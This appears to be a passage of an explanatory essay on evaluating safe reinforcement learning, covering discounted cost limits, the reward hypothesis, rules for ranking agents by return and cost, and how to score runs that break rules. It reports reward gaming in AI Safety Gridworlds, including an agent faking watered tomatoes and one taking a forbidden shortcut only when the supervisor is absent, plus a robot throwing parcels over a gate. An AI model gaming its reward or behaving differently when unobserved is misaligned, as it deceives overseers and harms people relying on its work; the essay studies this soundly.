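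Most of these methods need to experience a violation before they can learn to avoid it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the policy used in every training episode, not just the final policy, to have an expected cost within the limit. The agent learns a model of its environment and samples many versions of it that fit the data so far. It uses only policies that stay within a tightened limit in all of these versions. As the agent collects more data, the versions become more alike, and it can safely try more policies.

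Vignola and colleagues prove that this works with high probability when the agent uses a kind of statistical model called a Gaussian process. The proof may require a very large number of sampled versions, though far fewer were enough in their experiments. It also assumes that at least one policy is known from the start to be safe in every environment the designer considers possible. The delivery robot could start with the long route if somebody already knew it was safe.

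### What discounting does to costs

Many papers define J_C with a discount, by analogy with the return:

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ].

Discounting the cost changes what the limit means. Suppose an agent has a 2.5% chance of a violation at every step of a 1,000-step episode. Its expected undiscounted cost is 25, but at γ = 0.99 its expected discounted cost is about 0.025 × 100 = 2.5. An operator who wants to allow violations at this rate would have to lower the limit from 25 to 2.5.

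Even then, the discounted limit allows very different behaviour, because it depends on when the violations happen:

| Violations in a 1,000-step episode | Undiscounted cost | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Discounted, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2.5% chance at every step | 25 | 2.5 | 15.8 |
| The first three steps | 3 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| 100 in a row from step 500 | 100 | 0.42 | 57.7 |
| Every step from step 138 on | 862 | 25.0 | 503 |

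With a limit of 2.5 at γ = 0.99, an agent with three violations at the start fails, but an agent with a hundred violations in the second half passes. If the operator forgets to convert the limit from 25, an agent can break the rules at every step from step 138 to the end and still pass. At γ = 0.999, the converted limit would be 15.8, and the agent with a hundred late violations would fail.

Current benchmarks mostly avoid this by leaving the discount out of the score. Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX define their constraints with discounted costs, but both report the undiscounted cost per episode and compare it with a limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues describe their undiscounted results as empirical estimates of the discounted quantities, which is misleading because the two can differ by a factor of ten or more. The undiscounted cost is still better to report because it counts late violations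 in full.

The discount can affect training even when the score is undiscounted. In one of the Lagrangian methods in CRAX, the weight λ rises as long as the cost per episode exceeds the limit, while a separate network estimates the future cost of each action. If that network discounts at 0.99, a violation several hundred steps after the action that caused it will add little to the action's estimated cost, so the agent will do little to avoid it.

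If the limit on cost is zero, discounting makes no difference, because a discounted sum of non-negative costs is zero exactly when the undiscounted sum is zero. For other limits, the worst case is when all the costs fall on the last step, where discounting reduces them most. In an episode of at most H steps, the undiscounted cost is therefore at most 1/γ^(H−1) times the discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, this factor is about 1.5 for H = 40, so a discounted limit would still give our delivery company a useful guarantee. For H = 1,000, the factor is about 23,000, which makes the guarantee useless.

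Similarly, the delivery robot's discounted return is positive exactly when it has some chance of arriving safely, whatever the discount. But a higher return doesn't imply a higher chance of safe arrival, as the two routes show at γ = 0.99.

### Average limits and single episodes

Even without discounting, a limit on the average cost doesn't limit the cost of any one episode, as Tetteh and Fleming's example showed. It can still limit how often very costly episodes happen. If costs are never negative and average at most 25, at most one episode in four can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most one in forty can have a cost of 1,000 or more.

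Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints. An operator can limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some amount, limit the CVaR of the cost, or require a low expected cost in every state. They didn't test any of these in Safety Gym, and the average cost remains the usual criterion.

Researchers often also average over training runs and tasks, which can hide more violations. Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained algorithms they tested had average costs within the limit on the velocity tasks. This is true of the average over the six single-robot tasks, but TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on one of them was 2.38 times the limit. Its low costs on the others brought its average down to 0.98 times the limit.

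Safe *offline* learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data, has the same problem. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, FOCAL, meets the cost limit on all 26 tasks tested. The researchers trained three agents per task, ran each for 20 episodes and called the method safe on a task if the average cost across the three agents was no higher than the limit. On one task, where a car has to reach goals, the average was 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 between the three agents. Three numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation that large, so at least one of the agents exceeded the limit.

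FOCAL is meant to achieve safety in every state, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that this standard test doesn't check for that. In FOCAL, a state is feasible if some policy can avoid all violations from there on. The method learns to increase the return in states it classifies as feasible and to reduce violations in the others.

To decide which states are feasible, FOCAL uses a signal h, which is −1 in states without a cost and 25 in states with one. The hazard value of a state is the highest h that will occur from there on if the agent acts as safely as possible. A state is feasible if its hazard value is zero or less. FOCAL can't compute this value exactly, so it estimates it with a discounted update,

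V(s) = (1−γ)h(s) + γ max( h(s), V(next s) ),

which approaches the true value as γ approaches 1.

A short calculation shows what the discount does here. Suppose the environment is deterministic and a violation is now k steps away and unavoidable. The value is 25 at the violation, and each step back from it multiplies V + 1 by γ, so

V = 26γᵏ − 1.

At γ = 0.99, this value is positive only within 324 steps of the violation, so the update classifies a state as feasible if a violation is unavoidable but further away than that. It never classifies a state as infeasible if the agent can stay safe forever from there, because such a state has a value of −1 at any discount. If h were 1 instead of 25 in states with a cost, the value would be positive only within 68 steps of the violation.

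### A score the agent never sees

A cost function covers only the harms that somebody thought to record. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, was an early attempt to test for harms that the reward leaves out. In each of its eight small grid worlds, the agent receives an ordinary reward. The researchers also calculate a second score, which Ray and colleagues describe as a hidden performance function, to evaluate whether the agent is achieving its objective safely. The agent never sees this score, so it can't learn from it.

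In four of the worlds, the two scores differ. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent could move it back. The reward counts only the steps and the arrival at the goal, but the performance function also subtracts points for the stuck box. In another world, the agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can water the tomatoes or step onto a square with a bucket, which changes what it sees so that all the tomatoes look watered. In a third world, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut, but only when the supervisor is there. The performance function counts the shortcut against the agent either way.

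In the other four worlds, the reward and the performance function are the same, and the difficulty is to behave well despite changes or dangers in the environment. Ray and colleagues point out that only one of the eight worlds is meant to measure safe exploration.

Leike and colleagues tested A2C, a simple actor-critic method, and Rainbow, the extended version of DQN, both of which were modern at the time. Neither solved the eight worlds satisfactorily. Where the reward and performance functions differed, an agent could earn a high reward and still perform badly on the performance function.

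The test evaluates the reward as much as the algorithm, and it shows what can happen when a designer overlooks something. Nobody told the agents about the box, so an algorithm that learns only from reward has no reason to take the longer route. One could call this unfair, but agents are in the same position whenever a designer leaves something out of the reward.

A hidden score is useful only while it stays out of training. If researchers use it to choose between algorithms or settings, they will gradually favour agents that happen to avoid the particular harms it measures, even though no agent ever receives the score.

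The delivery robot could fail in the same way. Suppose it gets its reward when a scanner at the customer's gate registers the parcel, and it learns to throw the parcel over the gate instead of driving up to the door. This saves five steps on the long route, which raises its return at γ = 0.99 from 0.676 to 0.711. It has no collisions, so its recorded cost stays at 0. By both measures, it is at least as good as before, even if one parcel in ten now arrives broken. The company would have to inspect the contents of some parcels to detect the damage.

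## Ranking agents on performance and safety together

An operator who records return and cost separately still has to pick one robot. The choice is easy if one robot has both the highest return and the lowest cost. Usually the better performer does more damage, so she needs a rule for how much damage its performance is worth. One option is to go back to a single score by including every harm in the reward.

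### The argument for a single number

The argument that one return is enough has three premises:

1. A reward can express everything that matters about an agent's behaviour.
2. The designer can fix the weight between task and harm in advance.
3. The expected discounted sum of the rewards is the right summary of an agent.

If all three hold, the agent with the highest averaged discounted return is the best agent, and a separate record of cost can't change the ranking.

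The best-known defence of the first two premises is *Reward is Enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising a reward, given as a single number per step, is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They accept that an agent may have several objectives, but reply that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different attitudes to risk. They also argue that a method designed for a special case, such as several objectives, usually doesn't carry over to other cases, whereas a solution to the general problem also solves the special ones. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote and dispute these passages in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

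Silver and his co-authors were asking what it takes to produce intelligence, which is a different question from how to rank two finished agents. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, offer more direct support, because they work out exactly when a reward can express a goal. They start with a person's preferences over histories, where a history is everything that happens in a run, and over lotteries between histories. Her preferences have to meet five conditions:

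- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

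The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility u whose expected value ranks all lotteries the way she does. The fifth lets us split the utility into steps. If t is the first step and h is the rest of the history, then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is a reward that depends only on the step itself. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward and discount exist if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

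This result strongly supports the first premise. It covers goals with and without an end, and it covers a designer who cares about things the agent can't observe, since she can base the reward on her own observations. An efficient algorithm can construct the reward from the preferences, but someone has to supply those preferences. It would not have helped the company whose robot threw parcels over the gate, because nobody there had considered broken parcels.

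Some reasonable goals also fail to meet the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Suppose an operator can't say whether ten late parcels are worse than one bruised pedestrian. If she were indifferent, an eleventh late parcel would make the late parcels the worse outcome. If she still can't say, her preferences are incomplete, and a designer who assigns weights to the two harms is making the decision for her.

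The fifth condition causes a different problem. Suppose the company wants its robot to alternate between Mill Lane and Park Street, to spare the residents. The company's preference between the two streets then reverses after each trip. Multiplying a preference by a number that is never negative can't reverse it, so the condition fails, and no reward based on the latest step alone can express this goal. In this example, including the previous street in the state is enough to fix the problem.

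The theorem gives less support to the third premise, because it allows γ to differ from step to step, while the averaged discounted return uses a constant γ. Bowling and colleagues cite earlier work by Pitis, who showed that a fixed discount can't capture every preference we might consider rational. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly concludes that preferences may require a second signal that multiplies later rewards, even if they meet the classical axioms and don't depend on the past. A plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. So an operator can be rational and still disagree with a ranking by expected return at γ = 0.99.

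The operator may also care about how much returns vary. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the operator subtracts k times the variance from the mean, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25k. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1 and is better when k exceeds 2. The agent has to remember its first reward to do this, and Bowling and colleagues again solve the problem by adding that reward to the state. This makes the preferred policy optimal, but an evaluator also has to rank the other policies, and a reward that makes the right policy optimal can still rank the others incorrectly.

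### Three agents that no fixed weight ranks correctly

The second premise, that the designer can fix a weight, is where Vamplew and colleagues concentrate their attack. They agree that one can always add up several objectives with fixed weights, but point out that this limits which solutions an agent can find. A small example shows how. Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode, and three agents have these averages:

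| Agent | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 |
| B | 9 | 24 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

A breaks the limit, and B has a higher return than C, so B is the best agent within the limit. If we instead score each agent by its return minus λ times its cost, B beats A only if 9 − 24λ > 20 − 60λ, which requires λ > 0.306. B beats C only if 9 − 24λ > 5 − 5λ, which requires λ < 0.211. No λ satisfies both conditions, so B never ranks first. A ranks first for λ below 0.273, and C ranks first for λ above 0.273.

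On a graph of return against cost, the straight line from C to A passes through a return of 10.2 at a cost of 24. B lies below this line, so no fixed weight ranks it first. The operator therefore won't find B by trying different weights, even if it is exactly what she asked for.

The limit conflicts with independence, one of the conditions of the reward theorem. The operator prefers B to A because A breaks the limit. Suppose she uses C in two thirds of all episodes and must choose A or B for the rest. With A, the average return is 10.0 and the average cost is 23.3. With B, they are 6.3 and 11.3. Both mixtures are within the limit, so she now prefers A for its higher return, although independence requires her to still prefer B.

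Her preferences also violate continuity. She prefers B to C and C to A, so continuity requires some mixture of B and A to be exactly as good as C, but none is. If A runs in at most one episode out of 36, the mixture stays within the limit and has a return of at least 9, so she prefers it to C. If A runs more often, the mixture breaks the limit and she prefers C. Bowling and colleagues give their own example of both failures and credit Szepesvári with showing in 2020 that a constrained problem generally can't be turned into an ordinary one by combining its rewards.

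A defender of fixed weights can reply that the operator shouldn't want B. If she picks A at random in about 35% of episodes and C in the rest, the average cost is 24, the same as B's, but the average return is 10.2 instead of 9. At λ = 0.273, this mixture scores the same as A and C, and higher than B. So it was right to reject B, at least if the limit applies to the average cost.

Results on duality support this reply, though not as fully as some authors suggest. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, state that methods with an adjustable weight are guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, given infinite data, because constrained decision processes have no "duality gap". This means that the best return within the limit equals the smallest value, over all λ, of

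the highest achievable (return − λ × (cost − 25)).

In our example, both are 10.45. The operator reaches this return by using A in 36% of episodes, which brings the average cost to exactly 25. But, as with the delivery robot's two routes, A alone scores just as well at the right weight, so the weight doesn't tell us which policy to use. (If she can't mix agents, there is a gap, because her best return within the limit is only 9.)

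There is also a good objection to the mixture itself. If every episode with A has a cost of 60, more than a third of all episodes go far beyond the limit, while B never exceeds it if its cost is always 24. Whether this matters depends on what the cost measures. If it measures noise and the company has a monthly allowance, quiet days can reasonably offset loud ones. If it counts steps spent dangerously close to pedestrians, C's safer episodes do not help the people who encounter A. A tail measure such as CVaR would show this difference between the mixture and B.

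If the limit applies to every episode, a single score can rank B first. This score subtracts k for each unit of cost above 25 in an episode, rather than for every unit. A then scores 20 − 35k, B scores 9 and C scores 5. B ranks first for any k above 0.31, and it also beats every mixture of A and C. An agent can learn from this score if its state includes the cost so far, much as in the method of Jiang and colleagues.

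The example therefore rules out scores that apply a fixed penalty per unit of harm, but not every way of combining performance and safety into one score. However, to write the new score, the designer must already know the limit and must record harm separately to apply it, so the score depends on the separate specification it was supposed to make unnecessary.

Vamplew and colleagues raise two further objections. Some people rank outcomes lexicographically, comparing safety first and looking at performance only to break ties. No finite weight can express this ranking when costs can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, although a large enough λ can for three agents with known costs. They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster when priorities change. If the operator lowers her limit from 25 to 10, she can switch from B to C by looking at the table, while someone who stored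 only the combined scores would have to test the agents again.

They also reverse the argument that Silver and his co-authors make about generality. A single reward is the special case in which the number of rewards is one, so a method for several rewards can handle it, while the reverse isn't true. This seems right about methods, but an evaluator with several numbers for each agent still has the original problem of choosing one.

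### Rules for combining return and cost

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the choice without a fixed weight. To show how they differ, we add a fourth agent, D, which never moves and has a return and cost of 0. We also assume that A, B and C reach their goal in every episode and that their costs never vary.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Return − 0.2 × cost | A, B, C, D |
| Return − 0.5 × cost | C, D, B, A |
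| Limit first, return second | B, C, D; A is excluded |
| Dominance | No agent ranks above another |
| Return divided by cost | C, B, A; D is undefined |
| Share of episodes that reach the goal within the limit | B and C tie at 100%; A and D get 0% |
| Lowest cost among agents with similar returns (0–10 and 10–20) | D, C, B; A has no competitor |

A, B, C and D each rank first under at least one rule in this table, so anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can favour almost any agent.

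Checking the limit first and then ranking by return fits the constrained problem directly, but it depends on the limit being right and the cost being measured accurately enough to apply it. B's measured cost of 24 is only one unit below the limit. If the standard error of the cost is 2, an agent with a true cost of 26 would measure 24 or less about one time in six. Exceeding the limit slightly can also lower an agent's rank sharply. An agent with a return of 100 and a cost of 25.1 would rank below D, which does nothing.

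Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with dominance, where one algorithm dominates another if it has a higher reward and a lower cost. Dominance needs no weight or limit, so it is the least controversial of the rules. It suits the operator who can't compare late parcels with bruises, because it doesn't require her to. However, it often gives no answer, and D can never be dominated because its cost is 0 and no cost is lower. Allowing mixtures settles one of our comparisons, because running A in 34% of episodes and C in the rest gives a return of 10.1 and a cost of 23.7, which dominates B.

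Even dominance depends on how we measure safety. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, trained a simulated swimming robot with two kinds of adjustable weight. One is the responsive kind that Ji and colleagues had tested. The other is their own method, which also estimates disturbances in the cost and compensates for them. The trained policies had these results:

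| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, responsive weight | 30.10 | 22.44 | 28.0% |
| PPO, new method | 29.39 | 16.77 | 14.2% |
| TRPO, responsive weight | 28.72 | 21.34 | 37.9% |
| TRPO, new method | 36.32 | 19.03 | 12.2% |

If we measure safety by average cost, neither version of the new method dominates the other, because TRPO has the higher reward and PPO the lower cost. TRPO with the new method dominates all the other agents if we use the violation rate instead. With the responsive weight, TRPO has a lower average cost than PPO but breaks the constraint considerably more often, presumably because PPO's violations are larger.

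When neither algorithm dominates, Wang and colleagues compare the two algorithms' ratios of reward to cost. Doubling both an agent's reward and its cost leaves this ratio unchanged, which is hard to accept as a measure when the cost is serious harm. The ratio also strongly favours agents that do very little. An agent with a return of 0.1 and a cost of 0.01 has a ratio of 10, and would easily rank above A, B and C.

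A more basic defect is that the ratio depends on where the designer sets zero for the return. Suppose each episode now begins with a fixed charge of 4 for electricity. All returns fall by 4, and the agents behave exactly as before. The ratios change from 0.33, 0.38 and 1.00 to 0.27, 0.21 and 0.20, so the order C, B, A becomes A, B, C. When returns are negative, the ratio ranks the agent with the higher cost first if two agents have the same return. An agent with a return of −10 and a cost of 50 has a ratio of −0.2, which is higher than the −2 of an agent with the same return and a cost of 5.

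The ranking can also depend on whether the ratio of reward to cost uses maxima or averages. Wang and colleagues trained a robot to navigate around obstacles, with a recovery policy that takes over when danger is high. Two variants of their method add a reward for agreeing with the recovery policy. Dividing the highest reward during training by the highest cost gives 1.23 for the basic method and 1.05 for the first variant. Dividing average reward by average cost gives 2.56 and 2.68, which reverses their order. The first ratio is hard to interpret because the two maxima may come from different moments in training.

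Ratios are more useful when the rewards are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues also tested the trained policies with the recovery policy switched off. The basic method earned a reward of 23.7 at a cost of 8.0, and the first variant earned 22.2 at a cost of 4.3. The variant gave up 6% of the reward to avoid 46% of the cost, which looks like a good trade, but a reader can judge that better from the four numbers than from the ratios of 2.96 and 5.14.

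Girstl and colleagues instead propose the safe goal count, which is the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal and keeps that episode's cost within the limit. They argue that average return and cost don't show how much extra cost a higher return justifies. The count is also more stable than the average return, isn't distorted by a few extreme episodes, and remains comparable when the safe path becomes longer and returns fall.

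The main advantage is that D gets nothing. Girstl and colleagues tested their method and a range of existing algorithms on simple mazes of one to three rooms, with areas where each step costs 1 and a cost limit of 5 per episode. In the two-room maze, many algorithms got stuck in the corners, some because they had overreacted to the costly areas. An agent that stays in a corner does very well on cost alone, but its safe goal count stays at zero. The new method was the only one to reach the goal safely in more than 60% of episodes with two rooms and more than 30% with three. They acknowledge that they tuned their own method and left most of the others at default settings, which may account for part of its lead.

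A count of successful episodes treats all unsuccessful ones alike. With a limit of 5, a cost of 6 is as bad as a cost of 600, and both are as bad as an episode that does no harm but misses the goal. The count also rewards speed. Like average reward per step, it ranks the delivery robot's short route well above the long one in continuous work, despite the collisions, whereas the share of attempts that end in a safe delivery ranks the long route first. Girstl and colleagues sensibly report a rate as well as the count, since neither is enough alone.

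The last rule compares safety only between agents that perform equally well. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), the task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the safety measure is the largest angle the pole reaches. Lim and colleagues saved each method's agent every 100 training episodes, grouped the saved agents by return, and compared the methods' average angles within each group. Their method had smaller angles than the other methods in most groups, including the one with the highest possible return, 500.

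The comparison shows whether an agent is safer because it is more careful or only because it attempts less. The rival method CQL had small angles in several settings but performed poorly overall. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the same was true of their own method in the two most restrictive settings, where it appeared safe but was overly conservative.

This rule works only when agents have similar returns. No other agent in our table has a return close to A's, so we can't use the rule to assess the most dangerous agent. Wide groups bring back the original problem, since D ranks first in the lower group by doing nothing. Narrow groups may be empty, as some were in Lim and colleagues' comparison. The method also ignores how often an algorithm reaches a given return, so an algorithm that produced one excellent agent and 99 useless ones would do very well in the top group.

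Most of these rules need a minimum return to exclude agents like D. An operator could require a return of at least 4, or whatever a simple hand-written controller achieves, and apply her cost limit to the remaining agents. But a partly idle agent can still meet the minimum. Wang and colleagues saw robots shuttle back and forth at the edge of the danger zone because the task policy drove them in and the recovery policy drove them out. If this happens in one episode out of five, the average return may still be high enough.

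### Runs that break the rules

Before anyone combines performance with safety, someone has to decide what to do with runs in which the agent reached its goal by breaking a rule. The scorer can count them as failures, drop them or count them as successes. Suppose two robots make 100 deliveries each, and a violation means driving through somebody's garden:

| | Robot P | Robot Q |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered without a violation | 60 | 50 |
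| Delivered through a garden | 10 | 40 |
| Not delivered, no violation | 30 | 10 |
| Success rate if violations count as failures | 60% | 50% |
| Success rate without the violating runs | 67% | 83% |
| Success rate if violations count as successes | 70% | 90% |

P ranks above Q only if violations count as failures. Dropping the violating runs helps Q almost as much as ignoring the violations does. If Q drives through gardens whenever the road is blocked, dropping those runs removes its hardest deliveries from the test, while P's blocked deliveries still count as failures.

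Abbas and colleagues, whose robot arm appeared earlier, report success rates both with and without unsafe successes. On the real arm, their safety-driven agent grasped the object in 5 of 20 attempts and an ordinary agent in 3. Two of the five successes involved violations, so both agents had a safe success rate of 15%. If those two runs were excluded instead of counted as failures, the safety-driven agent's rate would be 3 out of 18, or 17%. The safety-driven agent also had more violations per attempt than the ordinary agent, with 0.40 collisions against 0.20 and 1.05 speed violations against 0.20. Abbas and colleagues suggest that inaccurate physics in the simulator may be the cause.

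They nevertheless claim an advantage of 2.5% on the real arm "without safety violations". This appears to be the average of the tie and a lead of 5 percentage points in a second test, which had an obstacle. The whole advantage therefore comes from one safe grasp by the safety-driven agent in that test, where the ordinary agent made none.

The choice can matter even more for language models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted violating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it dropped them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not regard these figures as robust, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest.

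A time horizon is measured in human working time and, unlike a discounted return, involves no sum of rewards and no γ. It can be very sensitive to scoring because it is the task length at which the success rate falls to one half. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the success rate changes the time horizon a lot. An average return has no such threshold, so reclassifying the same runs usually changes it less, but the scorer faces the same three options.

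How to count runs that break the rules depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that wants to know how much acceptable work it will get from a robot should count them as failures. Someone assessing how much damage a system could do should also see the results with these runs counted as successes, because a system that breaks the rules to complete a task has still shown that it can complete it. Dropping the runs is hard to justify for either purpose, unless the recorded violation was the tester's fault, as when a faulty sensor records a collision that never happened.
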